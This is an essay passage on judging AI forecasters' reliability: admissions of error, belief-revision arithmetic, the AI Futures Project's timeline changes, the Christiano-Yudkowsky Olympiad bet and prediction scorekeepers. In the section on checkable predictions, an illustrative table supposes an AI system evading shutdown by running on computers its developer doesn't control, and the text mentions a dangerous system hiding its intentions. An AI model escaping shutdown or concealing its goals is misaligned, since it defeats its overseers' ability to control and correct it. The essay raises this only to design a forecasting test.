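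Admitting a mistake is weaker evidence of care when everyone is doing it. If nine in ten careful commentators shorten their timelines after a famous report, and eight in ten careless ones do too, the change multiplies the odds that a commentator is careful by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Changing one's mind before it becomes fashionable is a better sign. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he had raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and warned that his guesses were unstable.

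Mowshowitz also says that what happens next matters, not past predictive failures. He is right for someone who can judge the evidence directly, because METR's measurements don't depend on who was wrong last year. A non-specialist can't judge those measurements, so past failures and what people did about them still matter.

### How often scientists admit errors

Most scientists who lose faith in their own findings seem to keep it to themselves. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited psychologists to explain in writing why they no longer trusted a result they had published. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) contains 13 of these statements, along with an anonymous online survey of 315 researchers from various fields. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of that group had made this public. The survey relied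 on volunteers, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

People may be reluctant to admit mistakes because they fear for their reputations, but that fear may be misplaced. Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015) gave 281 published scientists hypothetical cases in which other researchers failed to replicate a finding. The scientists overestimated how much such a failure would harm a reputation, and judged that admitting being wrong would lessen the harm. *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Susan Lu and colleagues, compared the earlier papers of scientists who had retracted an article with closely matched papers by others. Citations to the earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year, but the loss disappeared when the scientists had reported the error themselves.

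If commentators on AI share the scientists' exaggerated fear of admitting errors, their admissions are informative because they had to overcome that fear to make them. Admissions will become less informative once commentators learn that audiences reward them, because the careless and the calculating will then make them too. None of the three studies tested whether people who admitted errors were right more often afterwards. The closest evidence is Tetlock's, which concerns how far experts revised their beliefs, the fourth part of the test.

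### Counting admissions and reading silence

People who make more claims have more errors to admit. A commentator who makes forty dated forecasts and gets a quarter of them wrong has ten errors to admit, while one who makes four forecasts with the same accuracy has one. If each admits errors half the time, the first will have about five admissions on record, and there is an even chance that the second will have none. Counting admissions would favor the first and counting errors would favor the second, although the two are equally accurate and equally candid. A better measure is the share of a person's known errors that they have acknowledged.

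Lists of graded forecasts help with this, because each miss gives a reader a name and a date to search for. By August 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the twelve predictions it was following and judged four of those five wrong. Besides Hinton's, the misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger picks the loudest predictions, so its results are a poor guide to forecasters in general. Its verdicts also depend on how it words each test. For example, it judged Hinton's prediction by the number of radiologists.

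Without such a search, it is hard to tell whether a commentator who has admitted no errors made none or failed to admit them. Suppose that 60% of commentators have made a clear public error, that candid ones admit it 80% of the time, and that evasive ones admit it 20% of the time. A reader who knows only that a commentator has never admitted an error should multiply the odds that the commentator is candid by 0.52/0.88, or about 0.6, which is weak evidence. If the reader then finds a clear error that the commentator has not admitted, the factor falls to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the commentator has made no error, the reader learns nothing about candour from the lack of admissions. Critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of AI catastrophe, make the more serious charge that he has not acknowledged past mistakes, which a reader can check only against a list of those mistakes.

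## Consistency over time and changes of mind

People admire commentators for holding steady under pressure and for changing their minds, and either can be the right response to events. A view should change when something strengthens or undermines the reasons for it, and otherwise stay the same. So a reader has to know a speaker's reasons, as well as the conclusion, to tell steadiness from stubbornness.

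Two people might both expect human-level AI to take decades, one because she thinks AI's test scores will rise slowly, the other because he thinks high scores mean little for real work. A jump in scores removes her reason but not his. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a disagreement between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the company Mechanize over how much test scores mean.

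The forecasting company FutureSearch, which worked on the timelines research for *AI 2027*, set a good example by explaining why it kept its view that automated research will transform AI much more slowly than in the scenario. One reason was that Anthropic may be the company most focused on speeding up its own research, but it is also the most safety-conscious and so the most likely to slow down. Another was that Google is too large, slow-moving and regulated to drive such a scenario. Readers can watch whether Anthropic does slow down, and FutureSearch should respond if it doesn't.

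### How much a probability should move

An outsider can check some changes of mind without judging the evidence behind them. The method comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure a person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as p(1 − p), where p is the probability the person gives it. This is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster,

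expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p).

The rule holds because a rational forecaster can't expect her next probability to be higher or lower than her present one. If she did, she should change it now. So if p is her probability today and q is tomorrow's, the average of q is p. The average squared change then equals the average of q² minus p², and so does the average fall in uncertainty. Once the event happens or fails to happen, no uncertainty remains, so the movement she should expect over the whole period equals her uncertainty at the start.

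For example, someone estimating the chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. If it is tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

Suppose a commentator gives some AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and later says 50%, then 25%, then 60%. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.0625 and 0.1225, which add up to 0.275. Her starting uncertainty was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so she has already moved 1.7 times as much as the rule predicts for the whole period. At 60%, she is also less certain than when she began.

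A commentator whose estimate of the risk goes from 20% to 50%, down to 25% and up to 60% looks bad, but one such record proves little. A rational forecaster's estimates should not be expected to rise or fall on average, but any single series of them can swing widely. Starting at 20%, she reaches 50% at most 40% of the time, since 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. By similar arithmetic, she then falls to 25% at most two times in three, and climbs from there to 60% at most five times in twelve. The chance of all three moves is therefore at most one in nine. Out of a hundred careful commentators, several could easily have such a record, and their opponents would be sure to quote it.

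Showing from a single record that someone changed their mind too much takes far more movement. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above 2.69 would occur less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31, which would still take about eight swings between 30% and 70%. They also show that no single record can prove that someone moved too little. A skeptic who has given catastrophe a 1% chance for ten years started with an uncertainty of only 0.01, so the rule predicts hardly any movement. Someone who has said 50% for the same ten years is harder to defend, because she should expect 0.25 of movement eventually and must believe that she has learned little so far.

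Most people revise their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the rule to more than 3,000 volunteers who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found a far larger excess in workers' expectations about their wages, which moved more than five times as much as the rule allows. These findings are consistent with the evidence that frequent, small revisions go with accuracy, because each change is squared, so small steps add little movement. Ten steps of two percentage points add 0.004 to the total, while one step of twenty points adds 0.04.

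### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Few public voices have left as full a record as the AI Futures Project. The table shows the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the dates up to January 2026. The later dates come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

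| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The model behind *AI 2027*, which Lifland trusted only in part |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: errors in the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and early results from a new model |
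| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with personal adjustments |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do, and the strength of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | Two new methods, using programmers' speed and company revenue, gave similar dates |
| 10 November 2026 | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 (whole team) | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 (whole team) | METR's report on how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic |

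Augenblick and Rabin's test can't be applied to most of this, because it relies on probabilities running only from 0 to 1, and dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of reported averages, however erratic, could be normal for some rational person, and a sequence of median dates raises the same difficulty.

The group's published probabilities suit the test better, but they provide little evidence against its members. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that an "Automated Coder", an AI that can do all of a company's programming, would arrive by the middle of 2027. In August 2026 he gave the same chance that it would arrive by June 2027. His median had moved from the middle of 2032 to January 2030, yet his probability for the next year or so had hardly changed. Kokotajlo's biggest recent change can't fail the test. In August he gave a 50% chance that an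 AI would outperform the best human researchers at AI research before 2029. When a probability starts at exactly 50%, the squared change equals the fall in uncertainty, whatever the new probability is.

So the reasons for changing a forecast matter more than the arithmetic. The group's reasons pushed its dates in both directions, and they are specific enough for a critic to dispute. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how quickly AI's task length doubles from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take people one year, rather than three, at an 80% success rate.

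The revision of December 2025 deserves more suspicion, because the AI Futures Project said most of it came from rethinking rather than from events. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because it assumed a smaller boost to research from AI that still needs human programmers. Kokotajlo wrote that this clashed with his intuition, but that he mostly deferred to the model.

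The model turned out badly wrong on that assumption, and the careful revision had moved it away from one that was closer to the truth. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance.

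They responded well by publishing the 4% figure, listing possible causes of the model's failure, and calling that analysis highly preliminary. All of them now expect an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They had to make a large change because they had put such a low probability on what METR found. But they have just discovered that their model was wrong, so they have less reason than before to be confident in a new date.

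Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are also less independent than their separate columns suggest, since the two share a model and their forecasts mostly moved in the same direction after April 2025. Much of the field moved with them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) describes forecasts shortening sharply in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then lengthening later that year until they were longer than at the start.

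### Too late or too quickly

Two critics objected, for opposite reasons, when many people revised their views after METR's report. Mowshowitz thought many of them were only correcting an earlier failure to update. He had written in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the doubling METR found was "what has been obviously happening", and nine days later he asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say.

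His question, whether the forecaster would have predicted the finding, is a good check on anybody's change of mind. A forecaster who would have predicted it has no reason to revise. Lifland's history lends his criticism some support. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median for AGI moved earlier five times, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. He says he discounted short timelines at first because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. Someone who revises a forecast in the same direction after each of five pieces of news probably moved too little after the first.

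Karthik Tadepalli thought people, including himself, were changing their minds too quickly. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by 22 November he no longer trusted it. He argued that METR's report concerned only how far AI automates AI research. Most people with long timelines instead doubt that automated research would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything, so the report gave them little reason to change their views.

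Tadepalli also recalculated how much of Anthropic's speed came from AI. His explainer had shown that the figures added up if AI made each researcher seven times faster. He now calculated that, with such a speedup, Anthropic should rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which Tadepalli calculated implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. He thought extra computing power for experiments explained much of the rest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, added that estimates of task length based on METR's data were 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times what Google did.

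The two critics disagree less than their headlines suggest. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were overreacting, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Both critics could be right about the same person, because people tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. A commentator might have discounted months of strong evidence from the companies and then read too much into an informal staff poll in METR's report, which METR itself treated as very loose evidence.

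Non-specialists can't tell which pieces of evidence were strong, but they can see whether a speaker broke a change of mind into parts. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, did this well. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he separated two conclusions, that AI will soon automate AI research and that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. He moved strongly towards the first and moderately towards the second. He then split the second into three steps and said how far he had moved on each. He moved least on whether a shortage of computing power would hold research back, which he still thought plausible.

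### When a convert deserves extra weight

Some people change sides, and audiences find them persuasive. The philosopher Dax Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert's conversion can add weight to their testimony, sometimes enough that a novice should follow the convert against the consensus. But he says it does so only if the change seems to have been caused by evidence and not by bias. His example of a conversion that meets this condition is Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted climate change and came to accept that humans are its main cause.

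Bennington's harder case is the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who thinks a piece of an alien craft may be orbiting Jupiter. Loeb has taken criticism and risked his reputation. People don't usually do that without good evidence, but they also do it for attention, and an unpopular theory can attract a lot of it. So what someone lost or risked by changing their mind counts in favour of the change only after subtracting what they gained.

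A reluctant convert's acceptance of a conclusion can be stronger evidence for it than a lifelong believer's. Suppose an expert with strong reasons to resist a conclusion would accept it 30% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that it is true by 6. If an enthusiast would accept it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, his acceptance multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

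The same numbers show why one convert isn't enough. Each equally reluctant colleague who looks at the evidence and isn't persuaded multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If five such colleagues remain unpersuaded, and all six people judge independently, the convert's factor of 6 falls to about 1.3. Newspapers report the convert but seldom mention the other five. Conversions in the other direction count too. People who convert together after the same event provide less evidence than the same number who convert independently.

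Geoffrey Hinton is the most famous person to have changed his mind in the AI dispute. In May 2023 he left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or longer, but no longer did. Soon afterwards he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. His two main reasons were that chatbots hold far more knowledge than any person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and that many copies of one digital system can share what each of them learns, which brains can't do.

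Hinton's change of mind meets Bennington's conditions fairly well. His reasons concern how neural networks learn, which is his own subject, and the conclusion reflected badly on his life's work. He also gained a much larger audience, but he was already among the most celebrated people in his field. The change was narrower than many accounts suggest, because it was mainly about when such AI would arrive. He already saw AI as dangerous in 2015, when he told the New Yorker that he expected such AI no sooner than 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorise people.

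Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind is evidence that AI might overtake people sooner than experts used to think, and later progress has supported that view. It provides much less support for his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe, because that risk also depends on politics and on whether people can control such systems. Of the two researchers who shared the Turing Award with him, Yoshua Bengio also changed his view in 2023, but Yann LeCun saw the same systems and didn't. Hinton's earlier radiology forecast also overestimated how fast AI would progress.

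### Claims that vary with the audience

A speaker who seems to have changed their mind may only be addressing a different audience. Non-specialists can check this by comparing what the speaker told different groups, such as technical readers, journalists, legislators and investors, within the same few months. The predicted outcome, its probability and its date can each be compared. Simpler wording for a general audience is fine, but the probability should stay the same.

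*AI 2027* has one inconsistency that counts against it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented its scenario as their best guess about the future. But in *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answered "Sort of no" when addressing whether they really expected things to move that fast. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while they were writing, and others on the team had later dates. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

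The team disclosed in a footnote to the scenario that its medians were later. But people who saw only the title and the headlines came away with "2027", unlike blog readers, who learned that the team expected slower progress. The team added a plain explanation near the top in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The November 2026 update has the same weakness. Its title announces that the intelligence explosion looks like it will happen in 2027 "after all", although the team gives AI that could do all white-collar work only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving by the end of that year.

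Skeptics do this too. Narayanan and Kapoor kept their largest caveat, about AI that improves itself, in a footnote until Narayanan stated it in his keynote, which was a better place for such a large caveat.

### Definitions that move

A speaker can keep a claim but change its meaning by redefining words such as "AGI" and "intelligence". In *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, Toner avoids "AGI" because experts use it in such different ways. Readers can find such shifts by comparing the speaker's wording before and after the predicted event. A speaker may have good reasons for a new definition, but should still score the old prediction by the old definition.

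The clearest case on the proponents' side is a small one. *AI 2027* predicted how prominent AI would become in the public mind and named a survey to measure it. By August 2026 the survey showed no increase. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group called this its biggest error, but wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI did seem much more prominent than a year earlier. That may well be true, though someone trying to rescue the prediction would say the same thing, and the group still counted the prediction as a miss.

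The group has also openly changed two definitions. It switched from forecasting a "superhuman coder" to forecasting the Automated Coder, a somewhat weaker milestone. Then in August 2026 it announced that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. The second change matters more for scoring, because if governments or companies slow AI down, the group can say that its forecast never applied.

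People who doubt machines have changed what they count as intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He was right about chess and open about changing his mind. He was never a skeptic about AI catastrophe, but skeptics can make the same change without admitting it, by deciding after each AI success that the task never needed real intelligence.

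Vague wording lets a speaker change what they claim without changing the words. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which treats *AI 2027* as far off, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. If METR is right that AI now causes most of Anthropic's acceleration, whether the prediction holds depends entirely on what "meaningfully" means. When a commenter complained that another prediction on the list might be both true and false, the writer agreed that it was ambiguous and was content to leave it that way.

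The remedy is to define a prediction's terms before the result is known, and a critic can do this if the speaker won't. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the term precisely enough that the forecast could be proved wrong, gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, and credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all.

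## Predictions that could turn out false

A prediction can be impossible to prove false if it has no deadline, even when every term in it is defined. Ed Zitron, a publicist and podcaster who attacks the AI industry, says OpenAI and Anthropic will run short of money "at some point", according to the Miami Herald. If both companies are thriving in 2035, he can say that the point hasn't come yet.

A checkable prediction has four parts:

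- a date by which the event must happen;
- an outcome that people can observe or measure;
- a judge whom both sides accept;
- a stated probability.

Naming a judge matters because the loser of a bet may dispute the result. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet in which the two sides named a third person, Zvi, to decide the result if they couldn't agree.

The probability matters because a success rate means little without it. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if the partial successes count as half. That would be a very good result if the predictions had seemed unlikely when they were made, but a poor one if they had seemed safe.

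The figures people give for catastrophe have the opposite fault. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's "effectively zero". As quoted there, neither figure has a date or a measurable outcome. One way to fix this is to find an event that would come before any catastrophe and that one view makes much more likely than the other. The wording and numbers in this table are illustrative, and neither man has endorsed them.

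| Part | Proponent | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Before 1 January 2029 | The same |
| Outcome | An AI system runs for seven days on computers its developer doesn't control, although the developer has tried to shut it down | No AI system does this |
| Judge | Three people: one chosen by each side, and a third chosen by those two | The same |
| Probability | 40% | 98% |

If the event happens, a reader should multiply the odds on the proponent's view by 0.40/0.02 = 20. If it doesn't, the factor is 0.60/0.98, or about 0.6. The new question is narrower than the old one. A skeptic could say that an escaped program is a nuisance, not a catastrophe, and a proponent could say that a truly dangerous system would hide its intentions until much later. Both should raise these objections before 2029, because afterwards they will look like excuses.

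### Willing to be tested, and right

Someone who makes predictions in this form is willing to be tested. That willingness is separate from accuracy, and many people show one without the other.

In *futurist predictions* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu scored the old forecasts of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. One was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has attached dates to many of his predictions. An admirer counted 127 of 147 (86%) as right or nearly right. Luu went through the list the admirer had cited and got 7%. He also found that Kurzweil kept assuming that growth would go on accelerating, even though this method had failed. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to about 2029.

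Luu couldn't score the predictions of Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft because the time frames were too vague, but he thought they had foreseen with uncanny accuracy which technologies would matter. Bryan Caplan, the economist who later lost his exam bet, scored 100%. According to Luu, Caplan did this mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.

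Willingness to be tested is a sign of epistemic responsibility, but a weak one if the predictions are safe. A correct prediction is a sign of knowledge only if other informed people expected something else. A bet between two informed people is direct evidence that they expected different outcomes.

### The Olympiad wager

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky both warn of AI catastrophe, but they disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve. In November 2021 they looked for something to bet on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold within the contestants' time limits at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16%.

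The ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasters gave an outcome measures how strongly that outcome favours one over the other. If an AI won gold, the odds would move towards Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.16/0.08 = 2. If none did, they would move towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano expressed this in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds, so Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit and Christiano about an eighth of a bit.

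A bet like this usually teaches very little. Even if 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits,

so it would take about twenty such bets before he could expect to be one bit ahead. Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

The unlikely result came on 19 July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that its Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems perfectly. That earned 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold, and Christiano confirmed that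 he had lost.

Yudkowsky gave the actual outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, but the bet is much weaker evidence about whose general picture of AI is better. Christiano had at first suggested that readers shift their trust toward the winner by roughly that factor. A commenter called this far too strong and proposed a factor of about 1.05, partly because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

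Both men had also thought gold was unlikely. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A commenter on Christiano's post who said 30% did better than either, with 0.49. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worst because they had given the result a probability of 2.3%, a seventh of Yudkowsky's.

Christiano behaved very well throughout. Before the result, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also listed what the bet would not test, including whether AI progress is smooth in fields where many people are working.

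His rules for settling the bet, posted on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, show how much detail a simple question can need. Proofs would get no partial credit. A company couldn't enter a hundred systems and report the best one, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. One ambiguity still remained, because Yudkowsky had spoken of AI having the ability "by the end of 2025", which might have allowed late attempts at that year's problems. Christiano said he would have given that version 10%.

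He also pointed out that the choice of question was biased. Yudkowsky had picked the claim of Christiano's that he most disagreed with, and people are most likely to be wrong where a well-informed opponent most wants to bet against them. Christiano's first figure had been under 4%. He doubled it within the week after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, although AI had made no progress in the meantime. If he had stayed at 4%, the same gold medal would have favored Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of 4.

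### Four ways to keep score

Few public figures make bets this careful, so readers rely on people who collect and grade predictions. The grades depend heavily on which predictions those people collect.

The AI Forecast Ledger states how it will grade each forecast, links the evidence and has two AI models check the verdict. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts and counted one as a success. That sample is so small that even if half of all prominent forecasts came true, it would contain at most one success 19% of the time. Forecasts with the shortest deadlines also tend to be settled first, and these come from the people who expected AI to move fastest.

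The Ledger records only one success, Yudkowsky's side of the Olympiad bet, which it lists as a forecast that an AI would win gold. But Yudkowsky gave that a 16% chance, which means he thought it probably wouldn't happen. If the Ledger had listed Christiano's 8% in the same way, it would have counted as a success too.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists failures going back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took 39. It also lists Yudkowsky's 2001 guess that an AI able to improve itself would take off "probably around 2008 or 2010". He would look like a poor forecaster to someone who consulted only the Archive and a good one to someone who consulted only the Ledger.

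According to its *Methodology & scope*, the Archive includes a prediction if it names a year or short window and has failed, or is prominent and still open. It leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't show how often forecasters fail. It also covers only predictions that AI would arrive or transform society by some date, so it would not include someone who said in 2022 that AI would not do advanced mathematics this decade. That omits many errors, since Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated recent progress. The list is useful as a history of overconfidence, and its compilers say they intend "neither ridicule nor vindication".

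People can grade every prediction correctly and still report very different track records, depending on which predictions they count. Suppose a commentator makes 30 modest predictions, of which 24 come true, and 10 dramatic ones, of which 2 do. The full record is 26 out of 40, or 65%. Someone who counts only the dramatic predictions gets 20%. Someone who collects only failures finds 14, and fans who list only successes find 26.

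Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* avoided part of this problem by auditing many predictions by one person. Luu chose Zitron as the most widely cited AI skeptic he had seen. He began by disclosing his own possible sources of bias: index funds, some seed investments with little in AI, and a failed phone interview at an AI lab.

Zitron's predictions did badly. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces more of the audit. Zitron expected Cursor, which makes a coding tool, to sell at a fire-sale price and thought even $10 billion implausible, but it sold for $60 billion. He also said the AI bubble would burst no later than the second quarter of 2026.

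Luu also checked the reasoning, because the outcome of a forecast alone doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Zitron's claim about Meta relied on an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's traffic, which Meta's own figures contradicted.

Luu found that most of Zitron's predictions after November 2025 either couldn't be proved false or weren't yet due. Heer notes in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. A forecaster who has learned something should be able to make a new prediction with a date.

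The audit is damaging to Zitron but is weak evidence about skeptics of AI catastrophe. His claims mostly concern the industry's finances and whether its products are useful, and someone could be wrong about Meta's revenue and right that AI won't escape human control. Heer, who does not admire the industry, thinks other critics are far more qualified and sober than Zitron. Judging skeptics by the most quoted of them is selective in the same way as the Ledger, which chose the loudest forecasts.

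Panels avoid these problems by setting the questions in advance. Everyone answers the same ones, and every answer counts, including the dull ones. The Forecasting Research Institute could therefore make comparisons that would be impossible with a list compiled afterwards. Its 2022 participants did far better than members of the public, but the typical individual participant did worse than a formula that continued each current trend.

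A panel that runs for years can also show whose forecasts improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in forecasting AI test scores that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' probabilities had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The review recommends regular forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away.

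Panels have their own selection effects, because someone has to write the questions, and people who expect nothing to happen score well on questions about unlikely events. The results also mostly describe groups, so a reader can't use them to judge whether Yampolskiy or LeCun forecasts well. A reader can apply the method on a small scale by choosing one long interview or article from each speaker, at least a year old, and scoring every prediction in it. It is important to choose the text before looking up what happened.

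### What the scores leave out

Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe in advance, so scorekeepers have to use predictions about nearer events. The case for catastrophe has roughly three steps: AI will become extremely capable, it will pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and people won't be able to stop it. Near-term predictions mostly test the first. All twelve of the Ledger's forecasts concern what AI can do, or how soon it will match people or enter the workforce, and none concerns control. The Olympiad bet also concerned what AI can do and how soon, so Yudkowsky's win is some evidence that he judges the speed of AI progress well, but very little evidence that AI will kill people.

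Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could stake something on a surprising prediction, but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". One candidate was whether the world economy would double within four years at some point before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on something like this, but he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect any winnings until right before the end.

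Proponents can fairly reply that a theory may predict where a process ends without predicting each stage. Christiano thinks that events rarely refute a whole worldview and more often undermine it a little, which is a reason to make many small bets. That is a good answer for proponents who make such bets, but it doesn't help those who say that everything will look normal until it is too late, because no observation before the catastrophe could count against their claim. The claim may be true, but a non-specialist has no way to credit the speaker for it.

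Some skeptics reject this test. The computer scientist Recht (2026) argues in *The Reverent in the Right* that critics offer diagnoses, not forecasts. He points to essays from before 2020 that described the ambitions of the people building AI, and thinks the essays' criticisms are still valid. He finds predictions in one of them that are just as accurate as those in *AI 2027*. He says many of that scenario's predictions had already come true when it was published and many others have failed, including a 30% rise in the stock market this year. He concedes that none of the essayists would have expected AI to write code as well as it does.

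Recht's distinction works for claims about motives. It doesn't cover the claim that the risk is negligible, which is a forecast that its probability is close to zero. A skeptic who makes that claim should face the same tests as someone who warns of the risk. Recht's stronger point is that companies can make their own predictions come true. Anthropic was already planning to automate coding in 2021, so its success is evidence of skill and money as much as foresight. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wasn't building the systems that won him the Olympiad bet.

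In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Véliz (2026) considers the claim that AI has more than a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. Véliz advises asking who is making the prediction, what data support it and who gains if people believe it, and calls the record of predicting disruptive technology abysmal. These are sensible questions, but a poor record of prediction is also a reason to distrust anyone who is sure there will be no catastrophe.

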